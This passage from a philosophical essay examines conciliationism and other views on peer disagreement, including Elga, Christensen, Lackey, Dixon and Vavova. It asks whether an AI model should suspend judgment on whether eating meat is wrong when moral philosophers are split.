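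Enoch accepts that this allows some of the bootstrapping that Elga calls absurd. He argues that if you could never trust your faculties beyond what their track record supports, you would soon be a skeptic about everything, which is worse.

Martin Justin's *More Hope for Conciliationism* makes two replies. One distinguishes the general possibility of error from evidence that an error has occurred. You can trust your memory while knowing that it sometimes fails, and still doubt it when you remember last year's holiday being in Portugal and your partner remembers it being in Italy. Self-trust answers the general worry, but it doesn't show which of you has misremembered.

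Justin's other reply is that Enoch counts the disagreement twice, once against the claim and once against the peer. This is less convincing. If two thermometers of uncertain quality disagree, you should become less sure of the temperature and of both thermometers, and this doesn't count the disagreement twice. But Enoch does have to explain why your peer's reliability should fall further than yours, and the only explanation offered is that one of the two people is you.

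Enoch's argument for self-trust doesn't depend on where your starting point came from, so it can apply to an assistant whose judgments other people trained into it. An assistant's leanings on meat come from text that humans wrote and from further training in which developers favoured some answers over others. Human moral convictions also come from parents, teachers and the surrounding culture. An assistant that defers to philosophers still has to trust its own trained judgment to work out who they are and what they think, as any reasoner would.

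It doesn't follow that the assistant may favour its own verdict over the philosophers'. Kelly's point about teachers applies here: if the assistant leans towards vegetarianism because many of the writers it learned from did, its leaning adds no evidence to theirs. Its developers could also have trained it to lean the other way and sound just as convinced. They can test this by retraining the model and comparing the results, whereas someone raised as a vegetarian can only suspect that a different upbringing would have left her just as sure of the opposite view.

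Developers can also treat the assistant as one instrument among others, which Enoch says a thinker can't do with herself. They can compare its answers with those of other systems and of people, and they don't have to start from its beliefs. If the beliefs that matter are the developers' own, Enoch's argument may entitle them to trust their own moral judgment, but a user who asks the assistant about meat is then getting the company's opinion.

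### When the case was strong to begin with

On Jennifer Lackey's justificationist view, the right response to a disagreement depends on how well justified your belief was beforehand. As Croce explains it, you should conciliate if your justification was modest, as with an ordinary memory of a holiday, but you may hold firm if it was very high. If a friend who seems competent denies that 3 + 3 = 6, or that someone you both know is sitting at the table, you have good reason to conclude that something is wrong with your friend. Lackey therefore rejects Independence, since your strong justification for the disputed belief can show that the other person isn't a peer on this occasion.

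Justin objects with a case about a pilot, Rory, who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her instruments support that answer to a degree of 0.99. Her co-pilot then points out that at this altitude they are at moderate risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. Pilots with hypoxia get such calculations right only half the time. Justin thinks that on Lackey's view Rory could dismiss the warning because her belief is so well justified, which would mean using the calculation as evidence of its own reliability.

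Lackey has a possible reply. Turnbull and Sampson, in *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement*, note that on her view strong justification isn't enough to hold firm. You also need a "symmetry breaker", a reason to think you are in some respect better placed than the other person. Rory has none, since hypoxia would affect her without her noticing. At the dinner table you have one, because you can tell that you aren't joking. But Christensen already lets conciliationists rely on that kind of difference, so the reply brings the two views closer.

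Extreme cases are also a problem for conciliationists. In another of Justin's examples, an otherwise well-informed colleague, Max, tells Rory that the Black Death never happened. To let Rory dismiss him without giving up Independence, Justin narrows the principle so that she has to set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement puts in doubt. Here, that is the common historical knowledge on which she and Max are peers. She may still rely on a magazine article she has just read about the plague. Justin admits that the answer is less clear if Max has read the article too. Lackey's explanation is more natural here, because it is hard to believe that Rory's right to dismiss Max depends on what she has read.

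Lackey's view would let an assistant hold firm on very well-justified moral claims, such as that slavery is wrong. Experts hardly disagree about those, so step 2 doesn't apply to them. On eating meat, each side thinks it has the much stronger case, and an assistant would have to settle that dispute before it could claim the high justification Lackey requires.

### Splitting the levels

The views so far assume that your belief about a question should fit your belief about how well your evidence supports it. Defenders of *level-splitting* deny this. They hold that you can rationally believe a claim while thinking that your evidence may not support it. A peer's dissent could then make you doubt your reasoning about meat without changing what you believe about meat. Titelbaum takes the opposite approach, starting from the premise that this kind of mismatch is irrational.

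Turnbull and Sampson report two objections by Sophie Horowitz to believing something while thinking your evidence doesn't support it. You would have to think you were lucky to arrive at the truth. You would also have to regard your evidence as misleading while keeping a belief you could simply revise.

Turnbull and Sampson defend a milder kind of level-splitting. In their example, Peyton and Brenna regard each other as peers in ethics. Brenna is a cultural relativist, so she counts their culture's acceptance of eating meat as relevant and concludes that eating meat is permissible. Peyton thinks that what a culture accepts is irrelevant and that eating meat is wrong. If Peyton is entitled to hold firm, she can believe that eating meat is wrong and also that the relevant considerations, as Brenna understands them, don't support that conclusion. She needn't think she was lucky, because she still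 thinks the considerations she herself accepts support her view.

This avoids the objections because Peyton's beliefs are consistent. She thinks her own evidence supports her belief, and merely acknowledges that someone who counted different things as evidence would reach another conclusion. Turnbull and Sampson assume that she may hold firm, and don't try to show it. Horowitz's objections still apply to the stronger kind of level-splitting.

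An assistant in Peyton's position could tell a user that eating meat is wrong and then explain which assumptions would lead to the opposite view. That answer might be useful, but the assistant would still need another argument to show that it is permitted to keep its belief. With the stronger kind, it would have to say that eating meat is wrong and that it might have no good reason to think so.

### Can the same evidence support two answers?

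Much of this debate depends on *uniqueness*, the claim that a body of evidence supports at most one rational attitude towards any given proposition. *Permissivism* is the denial of uniqueness. As Jackson and LaFore point out in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, permissivists need only hold that some bodies of evidence allow more than one rational attitude. They can accept that most do not.

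Kelly argues that the equal weight view depends on uniqueness. Suppose your credence in some claim is 0.7 and mine is slightly lower, on the same evidence. Both are perfectly reasonable, and each of us has known all along that someone could reasonably hold the other's. Then we meet. The equal weight view requires us both to change, but neither of us has learned that anyone made a mistake. Kelly thinks a defender of equal weight has to say that the case is impossible because only one exact credence is ever rational, which is a very strong claim. (Kelly rejects uniqueness, but grants it for the sake of argument in the case of 0.8 and 0.2.)

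Defenders of uniqueness find it intuitive that there is an objective fact about what a body of evidence supports. Jackson and LaFore also discuss Roger White's argument that if your evidence allowed you to believe either a claim or its opposite, something unrelated to the truth would determine which you believed. White argues that you could even switch between them at will.

Permissivists answer that your standards settle the matter. One person may care more about believing truths and another about avoiding errors, or they may weigh the simplicity of a theory differently. Jackson and LaFore give the example of biologists who disagree about why *Stegosaurus* had plates and spikes along its back. Some think the plates and spikes regulated temperature, while others think they were for defence or helped the animals recognize one another. The biologists all have the same fossil evidence, and none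 seems irrational.

Most philosophers agree with the permissivists that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 70 percent of the roughly 1,000 who answered this question accepted or leaned towards that view, and 19 percent accepted or leaned towards the opposite view.

If they are right, one argument for conciliation is weaker, because a peer's dissent needn't mean that either of you has reasoned badly. But two people can both be rational and still not both be right. Justin describes two equally good copy-editors who check an article against a strict style guide. One counts 76 mistakes and the other 70. Perhaps both reasoned impeccably from different starting assumptions, but the guide allows only one correct count, and neither has any reason to think that the other is the one who got it wrong. Justin therefore bases conciliationism on accuracy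 and requires only that each body of evidence has at most one most accurate credence. (Justin finds this most natural for descriptive claims, so applying it to meat takes a further argument.)

The survey question also doesn't settle what the two people should do once they learn that they disagree, which gives them new evidence. A small range of reasonable credences, such as Kelly's 0.7 and slightly less, wouldn't justify staying at 0.9 when a peer is at 0.1.

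Permissivism is a stronger objection to the word "should" in step 1. Two companies could train their assistants on the same moral philosophy, but one might train its assistant to avoid error above all, and the other to risk more error in order to reach more truths. The first assistant might suspend judgment about eating meat and the second might not, and a permissivist could regard both as rational. An assistant would then be allowed, but not required, to suspend judgment, and its developers would have to choose on other grounds.

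### How much conciliationism needs

Justin's *More Hope for Conciliationism* (2025) answers the critics by dividing conciliationism into four claims: Independence, equal weight, the definition of peers by their accuracy, and the principle that evidence about your reliability should affect what you believe about the question itself.

The fourth claim applies as much to a pilot at high altitude or a doctor who has been drugged as it does to people who disagree. The right-reasons view and level-splitting are mainly objections to this claim, so their defenders need to explain why the pilot shouldn't become less confident about her fuel. As Justin notes, Lackey and, in later work, Kelly both accept some version of the claim. They disagree with conciliationists about how far a peer's dissent should move you and whether you may rely on your original reasons when you respond to it.

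Justin treats the fourth claim as a plausible working hypothesis and deliberately leaves open how large the effect should be. A critic could object that this leaves the hardest problem for a different debate. Justin concedes that conciliationism would probably fail if evidence of unreliability should change beliefs only slightly, but thinks this unlikely because any intuitive account has to explain why the copy-editors should lose confidence. Step 1 needs the stronger claim that the effect is large enough to move an assistant from believing that eating meat is wrong to having no belief either way.

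## Whether conciliationism undermines itself

Many philosophers who study disagreement have weighed the arguments for conciliationism and rejected it. Gausselin quotes Christensen's 2009 estimate that opinion on it was split roughly evenly. It therefore seems that conciliationists should doubt conciliationism itself.

Dixon, in *No Hope for Conciliationism*, states the problem as a short argument:

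1. If peers recognize that they disagree about a claim, they should suspend judgment on it.
2. Peers recognize that they disagree about conciliationism.
3. So they should suspend judgment on conciliationism.

The first premise is conciliationism itself, in nearly the same form as in the argument about assistants. The second is a factual claim about philosophers. A conciliationist could deny the second premise by saying that philosophers can seldom tell who their peers are, but then conciliationism would seldom apply to anyone, and it would give an assistant little reason to suspend judgment about eating meat.

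Averaging with an undecided peer can leave a belief in place, so milder versions of conciliationism might avoid undermining themselves. Dixon replies that such cases are unusual, because many people think conciliationism is false and its defenders also disagree about how to formulate it. Justin's version, which is based on accuracy, is as open to dispute as the others.

### Three charges

Philosophers have drawn three objections from this situation: that conciliationism leaves itself unjustified, that it reduces confidence in itself to nothing, and that nobody can follow its instructions.

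Dixon's short argument supports only the charge that conciliationism leaves itself unjustified, which is what "self-undermining" means here. A view can be true even if nobody is currently justified in believing it. If the critics all changed their minds, conciliationists could believe their view without breaking their own rule. Until then, Dixon argues, anyone who defends conciliationism while following it has to say something like "Conciliationism is true, but I don't believe it", which resembles G. E. Moore's absurd remark "It is raining, but I don't believe it." They also can't treat the restaurant bill case as adequate support for their view, however convincing it seems.

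One objection to conciliationism is that it would reduce your confidence to almost nothing in a dispute with someone who never gives way. Suppose you have a credence of 0.8 in some claim and your friend is certain that it is false. You average the two credences and move to 0.4. Your friend doesn't move, so you average again and move to 0.2, then to 0.1. If the claim is conciliationism itself, you end up almost certain that it is false. Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, answers that only your friend's original opinion gave you new information. You already knew that your friend was stubborn, so hearing the same opinion again gives you no further reason to move.

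Another calculation is meant to show that confidence in conciliationism can never settle. *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (Christensen 2013) describes Connie, who has a credence of 0.99 in conciliationism, and Steadman, an equally good philosopher who is just as confident of a steadfast view. After they talk, Connie drops to about 0.5. But now she thinks there is an even chance that she should have ignored him and stayed at 0.99, so she averages the two recommendations and rises to about 0.75. Since she is now more confident in conciliationism, she gives more weight to its recommendation of 0.5 and falls to about 0.62, and so on.

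Connie is using a formula for people who are unsure which rule to follow:

credence in a claim = (credence in rule A × the credence A recommends) + (credence in rule B × the credence B recommends)

Matt Weiner pointed out that the process does settle. Suppose Connie starts out certain of conciliationism and Steadman starts out certain that it is false. Conciliationism recommends that she lower her credence in it to 0.5, and the steadfast view recommends that she keep it at 1. The formula settles at a credence of two-thirds. Christensen still finds the reasoning odd, because the formula lowers Connie's credence in conciliationism to the extent that she thinks it is true and raises it to the extent that she thinks it is false.

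### Two disputes at once

The charge of inconsistent instructions is the most serious, because a rule that nobody can follow can't be the correct rule. Knoks illustrates the charge in *Conciliatory reasoning, self-defeat, and abstract argumentation* with a person who has two disputes at once. She believes in free will and conciliationism, but her friend Milo denies free will and her friend Evelyn denies conciliationism. The dispute with Milo could equally be about a moral claim.

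Suppose that on the arguments alone you would have a credence of 0.9 that eating meat is wrong.

1. Milo, a peer in ethics, has a credence of 0.1. Conciliationism tells you to move to 0.5.
2. Evelyn, a peer in epistemology, thinks you should have ignored Milo. She is as sure of this as you are of conciliationism, so conciliationism tells you to lower your credence in conciliationism to 0.5 as well.
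3. You now think it as likely as not that you should have stayed at 0.9 about meat. It seems that you should rely less on conciliationism and move back up. Connie's formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7.
4. But conciliationism still says that your credence about meat should be 0.5.

Following conciliationism has led you to a point where it seems to require credences of both 0.5 and 0.7. The problem remains even if Evelyn only made you less sure of conciliationism. Elga points out that losing some confidence in it should still change how you respond to later disagreements, and any such change conflicts with the original rule.

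Step 3 of the argument assumes that what you believe should fit what you believe about how to form beliefs, which philosophers call a *level-connection* principle. The conflict arises only if this principle holds because, as Christensen observes, conciliationism by itself lets you keep a credence of 0.5 about meat while doubting the rule that led you to it.

Conciliationists can't easily give up the principle, because without it Milo's disagreement could make you doubt your reasoning about meat but leave your belief unchanged. Defenders of level-splitting accept that consequence, but most of them reject conciliationism.

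Many other principles have the same problem, including some that hardly anyone would reject. Christensen gives the example of someone who thinks about a complex issue for ten minutes and reaches a conclusion. She then learns that many people, most of them smarter than she is, have thought about it for much longer and have independently and unanimously reached the opposite conclusion. Surely she should become less confident. But a similar group could also reject the principle that she should, and the principle would then undermine itself in the same way. Moderate steadfast views can undermine themselves too, since they give disagreement some weight. Only a view on which disagreement never matters, or never matters to someone who judged the original evidence correctly, avoids the problem. This suggests that the self-undermining argument against conciliationism is flawed, though it doesn't show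 where the flaw is.

### Exempting the rule from itself

Elga thinks the argument refutes any view that requires conciliation about everything. He compares such a view to the magazine *Consumer Reports* telling its readers to buy only toaster X and also to follow the advice of another magazine, *Smart Shopper*, which recommends buying only toaster Y. Readers can't take all of that advice. A magazine's recommendations are inconsistent if one of them is to follow a competitor that disagrees with it.

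Elga concludes that any fundamental method, meaning one that no other method governs, must treat itself as correct. Conciliationists should therefore compromise about the weather, politics and meat, but not about how to respond to disagreement. To answer the charge that this exception is special pleading, Elga imagines a reader complaining that *Consumer Reports* has rated itself the best consumer magazine for 28 years in a row. The editors can reply that they have no choice, because they can't recommend their advice on toasters while saying that contrary advice is better.

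The reply explains why the magazine ranks itself first but gives readers no reason to believe the ranking. The editors of *Smart Shopper* could defend their own first place the same way. Likewise, a conciliationist and a steadfast philosopher could each consistently refuse to compromise about how to respond to disagreement.

Christensen objects that Elga's exception would require you to be certain of the rule, even though you arrived at it by the same kind of philosophical reasoning that you use on other hard questions, where you make mistakes. You have no grounds for thinking that you are unusually reliable about this question, or that you got lucky while better philosophers did not. You could reply that the arguments really do support your view, but anyone who judged the evidence correctly in another dispute could say the same, and conciliationists don't accept that reply there.

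Blessenohl (2015) makes a related objection in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*. The usual argument for conciliating is that a peer's disagreement is evidence of a mistake, and it applies to a dispute about conciliationism as much as to a dispute about eating meat. Someone who accepts both this argument and Elga's argument for exempting conciliationism from its own rule has arguments with contradictory conclusions. They need to say which part of the usual argument is wrong, and Elga doesn't do this.

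John Pittard tries to keep conciliationism from undermining itself by basing it on deference to peers. Blessenohl explains the proposal with Alice, a conciliationist, and Bob, who rejects conciliationism. Alice can defer to Bob by moving her credence towards his or by not relying on any premise he rejects. In most disputes she can do both. But if she lowers her credence in conciliationism because Bob disagrees, she relies on conciliationism, which he rejects. If she avoids relying on it, she has no reason to lower her credence. Pittard sees no ground for preferring either kind of deference, so a commitment to deference gives Alice no reason to change her mind about conciliationism, although it still gives her a reason to change her mind about eating meat.

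Blessenohl has two replies. The first is that most conciliationists care about deference because disagreement is evidence, and on this evidence Alice should shift her view. If you find a sentence in a reference book stating that everything in the book is fictitious, and you have considered the book reliable until then, the sentence should lower your trust in it at least a little. It would be strange to ignore the sentence because, if it were true, you would have no reason to believe it. Bob's opinion puts Alice in the same position with respect to evidence from disagreement.

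The other reply is that Pittard's defence covers only opponents who reject conciliationism outright. Suppose Bob has a credence of 0.7 in it and Alice is almost certain of it. He accepts the premise she needs, so she can defer to him in both ways, and she should move to 0.85. But then she has a credence of 0.15 in the steadfast view, which recommends staying at about 1. Mixing the recommendations gives 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 1, or about 0.87, so she again has two instructions for one credence. (Blessenohl gives the result as 0.92, but the objection needs only that it differs from 0.85.)

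### Living with the conflict

Christensen (2013) answers that the conflict is real but doesn't show that conciliationism is mistaken. On his view, rationality involves at least two ideals: respecting evidence that you have made a mistake, and having beliefs that fit your views about what your evidence supports. Usually you can satisfy both, and conciliationism follows from them. But when you get good evidence against conciliationism itself, whatever you believe will fall short of at least one of them.

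Other cases independently support the idea that ideals can conflict. When Kelly's mathematician loses confidence in her correct proof because her colleagues reject it, she responds sensibly but departs from what logic supports. Someone who accepts that ideals conflict in this case needs no new assumption to say that they also conflict in disagreement about disagreement.

Christensen admits that this answer makes a simple theory of rational belief less likely, and that it could look like an all-purpose excuse for incoherence. The answer protects conciliationism from refutation, but it leaves open what you should do about meat. If ideals conflict, somebody has to decide which should give way, and Christensen thinks this will vary from case to case. A person with two disputes still doesn't know whether to choose 0.5, 0.7 or something in between.

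Knoks tries to work out an answer using a formal model of reasoning, whose rules hold unless something defeats them. Under one rule, you accept a claim if your best reasoning supports it. Under the conciliatory rule, you stop relying on your reasoning about a claim if you are in genuine disagreement about it. You may use the conciliatory rule only once you have accepted conciliationism.

The dispute with Evelyn then produces a loop. You accept conciliationism, so its rule applies and you set aside your reasons for conciliationism. Now you no longer accept it, so the rule lapses and your reasons count again. In Knoks's first version of the model, no set of conclusions is stable, and the way the model defines what follows then makes every claim follow. Knoks fixes this with tools from argumentation theory, which studies how arguments defeat one another. In the revised model, arguments that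 defeat themselves support no conclusions, and the result is consistent advice to give up both your belief in conciliationism and your belief about the other disputed question.

Knoks uses degrees of confidence to defend conciliating about meat even after giving up conciliationism. Suppose you trust your reasoning about conciliationism more than your reasoning about meat. If conciliationism is true, you shouldn't rely on your reasoning about meat, because of Milo. If it is false, the reasoning you trusted more was mistaken, and it would be rash to rely on the reasoning you trusted less. Either way, it is safer to suspend judgment about meat. Littlejohn also sees nothing inconsistent in suspending judgment on both questions, and Knoks reports that Christensen had come to a similar view by 2021.

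However, under the model, you may keep your belief that eating meat is wrong if you are more confident in your reasoning about meat than in your reasoning about conciliationism, even if you are sure that Milo's disagreement is genuine. Knoks thinks it would be foolish to abandon one view because of another that you hold less firmly. But conciliationists normally deny that confidence protects a belief in this way, as Christensen does in the lottery case. Knoks requires the confidence to be rational, but Milo's disagreement is a reason to doubt that it is. The model shows that conciliationists can give consistent advice, though the advice is less conciliatory than many of them would want.

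### Following a theory without believing it

Other replies accept that conciliationists shouldn't believe their own theory and propose a different attitude towards it. Bryan Frances suggests that they follow it because it is closer to the truth than steadfast views are, while suspending judgment on whether it is true. Christensen answers that steadfast philosophers also deny that it is closer to the truth, so conciliationists should suspend judgment on that too.

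Will Fleisher's proposal is more promising because it doesn't require believing that conciliationism is likely to be true. As Dixon explains it, researchers can *endorse* a theory, which means they commit to developing and defending it for the purposes of inquiry. Scientists at the edge of a field often work on theories that are too uncertain to believe, and science would suffer if they all stopped. Philosophers can do the same with conciliationism, in the hope that new arguments will eventually produce agreement.

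Dixon objects that steadfast philosophers think conciliationism is false and so will probably deny that anyone should endorse it. This isn't very convincing, since a scientist can reject a rival's theory and still be glad someone is working on it. Dixon gives a better example of disagreement: Lara Buchak and Elizabeth Jackson argue that researchers may keep believing a theory while lowering their credence in it. If they are Fleisher's peers, a conciliationist should suspend judgment on whether endorsement is the right attitude.

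Dixon answers every reply in the same way. Any defence of conciliationism needs premises, and philosophers almost never agree about substantive premises. For example, Christensen and others reject Elga's exception, and Blessenohl rejects Pittard's argument. By conciliationist standards, a defence that peers dispute can't justify anyone in thinking that conciliationism survives. Since philosophers will probably go on disagreeing, Dixon concludes that conciliationists will almost certainly never be justified in believing their view.

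Dixon's argument doesn't show that there is "no hope", because a disputed reply may still be correct. If peers disagree about whether Fleisher or Christensen has solved the problem, a conciliationist should suspend judgment on whether it has a solution rather than conclude that it has none. The argument does show that conciliationists can't expect to win this debate by their own standards, and few of them claim otherwise.

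Dixon also holds that we should disbelieve conciliationism, not merely suspend judgment on it, on the principle that you should disbelieve any theory if you have good reason to think you will never be justified in believing it. This principle can't be right in general. Suppose philosophers will always be evenly divided over whether eating meat is wrong. By conciliationist standards, nobody will ever be justified in believing either that it is or that it isn't. A conciliationist who followed the principle would then have to disbelieve both claims, although one of them must be true. It makes more sense to suspend judgment permanently.

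### Peers who say they are not peers

Gausselin argues that conciliationists would have another problem even if they solved this one. In an example that builds on a case by Thomas Mulligan, Tom and Jimmy have both spent a summer studying a philosophical question. Tom regards Jimmy as his peer, so he suspends judgment when he finds that they disagree. The next day Jimmy says, "I'm not your intellectual equal," and advises Tom to ignore his opinions.

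Suppose Tom has a credence of 0.9 that Jimmy is his peer, and Jimmy's credence in the same claim is 0.1. If they are also peers about their own abilities, Tom should move to 0.5, so he no longer believes that Jimmy is his peer. But Tom suspended judgment on the philosophical question only because he thought Jimmy was his peer. Conciliationism first requires him to suspend judgment and then seems to require him to return to his original belief. Elga's exception for disputes about disagreement doesn't help, because this dispute is about Jimmy.

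It isn't clear that the instructions conflict, because Tom can consider both pieces of evidence together, as Elga's original formula allows. Suppose he thinks he would be 50 percent likely to be right in a dispute with a peer and 80 percent likely in a dispute with someone who fits Jimmy's description of himself. If he has a credence of 0.5 that Jimmy is a peer and 0.5 that Jimmy's description is accurate, he should be 65 percent confident that he is right. He does rely on Jimmy's judgment to reduce his trust in it, but people do the same whenever a reliable friend admits to being a poor judge of something.

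An assistant could face a version of this problem if its developers told it to treat moral philosophers as its peers, and many of those philosophers said that training in philosophy doesn't make anyone better at moral questions. The assistant would then have to consider their doubts about their own expertise when deciding how much weight to give their opinions about eating meat.

### An assistant that follows the rule

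A developer could adopt the rule "suspend judgment where experts are split" as a policy without believing conciliationism, just as a hospital can require a second opinion before surgery without a theory of how much weight it deserves. Dixon suggests in a footnote, without fully defending the claim, that a policy of conciliating would also be irrational if policies should rest on rational beliefs. But people often have good reason to act on a possibility without believing it, as when they insure a house they don't expect to burn down. A developer who is unsure about conciliationism could compare the harm of an overconfident assistant with the harm of one that gives up correct beliefs.

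If the developer adopted the policy because it thinks a split among experts makes the assistant's own judgment unreliable, the policy depends on a claim that steadfast philosophers dispute. The developer might instead think that one company shouldn't influence the moral opinions of millions of people. That reason doesn't depend on conciliationism, but it supports withholding the assistant's verdict, whatever the assistant believes, rather than suspending judgment.

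If the rule covers every question on which experts are split, an assistant that follows it should suspend judgment on the rule as well. It could do this without contradiction, as Littlejohn's reply suggests. If a user asked whether people should suspend judgment when experts disagree, the assistant would say that experts disagree about that too. But if the user then asked why it had no view on eating meat, the assistant could say only that its developers had chosen this policy, not that the policy reflects the correct theory of disagreement.

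The developer could avoid this by limiting the rule to moral questions, since conciliationism is a claim about rational belief, not morality. This limit is no more arbitrary as a policy than any other product decision, but it faces Blessenohl's objection to Elga if it is meant as a claim about rationality. If a split among moral philosophers is evidence that the assistant may be wrong about eating meat, a split among epistemologists is evidence that it may be wrong about conciliationism.

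Uncertainty about the rule also affects how far an assistant should move. Suppose again that it would have a credence of 0.9 that eating meat is wrong on the arguments alone, that conciliationism recommends 0.5 and that the steadfast view recommends staying put. If its credence in conciliationism is *c*, Connie's formula gives

credence that eating meat is wrong = 0.5*c* + 0.9(1 − *c*) = 0.9 − 0.4*c*

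| Credence in conciliationism | Credence that eating meat is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.9 |

An assistant with a credence of 0.5 in conciliationism should lose half as much confidence as a convinced conciliationist would. If belief requires a credence of at least 0.6, the assistant should stop believing that eating meat is wrong only if its credence in conciliationism is above 0.75. It is very unlikely to be that confident if it applies conciliationism to epistemologists' dispute about that theory.

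These numbers are only illustrative. The oddity that Christensen found in Connie's reasoning doesn't arise here, because the claim about meat isn't about the rule, but Christensen reports more serious problems with a closely related principle. The result also depends on the alternative to conciliationism. If a moderate view such as Kelly's were the alternative and recommended 0.7 instead of 0.9, an assistant with a credence of 0.5 in each view would end up at 0.6. An assistant that only leaned towards one side at first could suspend judgment even if it gave conciliationism little credence.

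The four-step argument about assistants has a similar difficulty. If step 1 is true and epistemologists are evenly split over it, people no better placed than those epistemologists to judge it should suspend judgment on it and, by step 4, shouldn't assert it. So someone who accepts the whole argument can't offer it as proof that assistants should withhold moral verdicts. They can still say what follows if conciliationism is true, and a developer who thinks it might be true has some reason to make an assistant less confident about the ethics of eating meat.

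## Whether the rule reaches moral disagreements

Critics of conciliationism often object that it would leave people with hardly any moral convictions. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about abortion, euthanasia, torture and the death penalty, so anyone who suspended judgment whenever such people disagreed would have no view on any of them. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness. He defends the equal weight view but agrees that rationality can't require people to give up so much.

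The objection threatens step 1 of the argument about assistants. If conciliationism has this consequence and the consequence is absurd, step 1 is false. If people should give up that much, step 1 survives the objection, but an assistant might have to suspend judgment on most moral questions users ask, not only on meat.

### Ann and Beth

Elga argues that people who disagree with you about morality often aren't your peers. He gives the example of Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions too. Even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, her views on these other questions lead her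 to expect that Beth is probably the one who is mistaken about it.

In arithmetic, you can separate one problem from the rest. If a friend gets a different answer to 5,243,324 × 922, you can judge her ability from her training and past results without relying on your own answer. You can rarely do this with a moral question, because your views on it depend on your views on many other moral questions.

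Beth might still count as a peer on the older definition, since Ann may consider Beth as clever, honest and well informed as herself.

On Elga's view, Beth's disagreement could even make Ann more confident. Suppose Ann thinks she gets 80 percent of such questions right and Beth gets 30 percent right, and that their errors are independent. If they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, Ann should be about 90 percent confident in hers.

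Friends who share your basic political outlook are at the other extreme. You would probably count them as peers on an unfamiliar political question, and if you then disagreed with them, you should think each side equally likely to be right. But these friends will usually agree with you, so you can keep many of your controversial convictions.

Elga says Ann should still hear Beth's arguments with an open mind, so this is not advice to listen only to people who already agree with you. The equal weight view only concerns how far the bare fact of disagreement should move Ann when she doesn't know Beth's reasons or doesn't find them convincing. It also requires you to move a good deal towards people who differ from you on only a few related questions, which is more than most people do.

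The reply doesn't show that Ann is entitled to hold the related disagreements against Beth. Ann discounts Beth's opinion on abortion because Beth is wrong about souls, infants and rights. She could equally discount Beth's opinion on souls because Beth is wrong about abortion, infants and rights, and do the same for the other two questions. She would then dismiss Beth on all four without any evidence from outside them. This looks very like deciding that you are the better judge of horse races because your friend keeps picking the wrong horse, which Elga calls absurd.

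Elga considers a similar objection, that Ann should treat the whole cluster as one compound question and ask how likely Beth is to be right about it. Elga replies that Ann has no opinion about this. You can say what you think of Jennifer Lopez setting aside the tabloids, but not setting aside the facts that humans have bodies and that the Earth exists, because too many of your other beliefs depend on those facts. The cluster around abortion is a large part of Ann's ethics, and without it she has no basis for rating Beth. She may know that Beth is good at mathematics or film criticism, but her opinion on whether such abilities go with good moral judgment depends on the same ethical views. So the equal weight view does not settle what Ann should believe about the cluster.

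This explains why Ann differs from the spectator at the races, who already had an opinion of her friend that didn't depend on any race. But it also leaves Ann with a weaker case than she seemed to have, because although she could regard Beth as the worse judge of abortion alone, she has no independent reason to think Beth worse, better or equal on the whole cluster of issues. Elga also accepts that if they disagreed only about abortion and a few closely linked issues, Ann might have to treat Beth as a peer and suspend judgment.

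### One dispute or several

Ann's right to her conviction therefore seems to depend on whether she and Beth are having one large dispute or several small ones. James Fritz's *Conciliationism and Moral Spinelessness* (2016) presents this as a dilemma.

If conciliationists define disputes narrowly, Ann has reasons from outside the dispute to distrust Beth. But then anyone who disagrees with other people widely enough can dismiss them. A fanatic with a hundred strange moral beliefs could cite ninety-nine of them against anyone who rejected the hundredth. Fritz objects that this permits dogmatism and makes too much depend on a superficial question. Whether abortion and the moral status of the fetus are one subject or two is mostly a matter of description, yet the answer could determine whether Ann may keep her belief.

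If conciliationists draw disputes widely, Ann has to set aside the whole cluster of beliefs, and they can say that she has no reason left to trust Beth. Fritz replies that the many background moral beliefs she and Beth still share give her a reason. He concludes that on either approach we have independent reason to trust people who reject our moral beliefs, so conciliationism requires us to revise even some of the beliefs that seem most secure.

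Rowland makes a similar point against Elga in *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*. People who disagree about abortion agree that slavery is wrong, as is torturing and killing innocent people for fun. We also often disagree about the moral status of animals with people whose moral judgment we otherwise trust. A vegetarian and a meat-eater may agree about almost everything else, which gives each good reason to regard the other as a peer. So Elga's answer gives an assistant little support for taking a side on eating meat.

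The wide approach is therefore a serious problem for conciliationists who want to keep firm views on abortion or eating meat. It less clearly threatens the most secure moral beliefs, because the people who reject those may have much less in common with the rest of us.

### How deep the disagreement goes

Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, accepts conciliationism and argues that it requires only a limited and reasonable amount of moral doubt. Her argument starts from Independence, which stops you from using disputed reasoning either to dismiss an opponent or to establish that she is your equal. So the more the two of you disagree about, the less you have to judge her by.

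Vavova compares three people who disagree with you about abortion. The first is a friend who agrees with you about every other moral question. The second is a political opponent who disagrees with you about many of them. The third, Clarisse, is a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with you about all of them. It seems that your friend's opinion should trouble you most and Clarisse's least. Conciliationism can explain this, since you have good independent reason to trust your friend's moral judgment and none to trust Clarisse's.

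Like Christensen in the case of the man in the foil hat, Vavova requires you to revise your belief only if you have good independent reason to trust the person who disagrees with you. You therefore don't have to show that Clarisse is a worse judge than you are. If you did have to show this about everyone who disagrees with you, you could be forced to give up all your beliefs by Zelda, who disagrees with you about everything, including whether snow is white. Because you agree on nothing, you have no independent reason to think her your equal or your inferior.

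Kieran Setiya, a moral philosopher and critic of conciliationism, finds this unsatisfactory. Elga's formula needs a prior estimate of who would be right. If you have none in Zelda's case, there seems to be no fact about how confident you should now be that cruelty is wrong, which is another form of skepticism. Vavova answers that conciliationism covers only one kind of evidence that bears on what you should believe. Similarly, a principle from David Lewis requires your credences to fit what you know about objective chances. If you know that a coin is fair, your credence that it will land heads should be 0.5. If you know nothing about the chances, the principle doesn't apply, and you have to rely on other evidence. Likewise, when conciliationism doesn't apply, your original reasons for condemning cruelty can support your belief.

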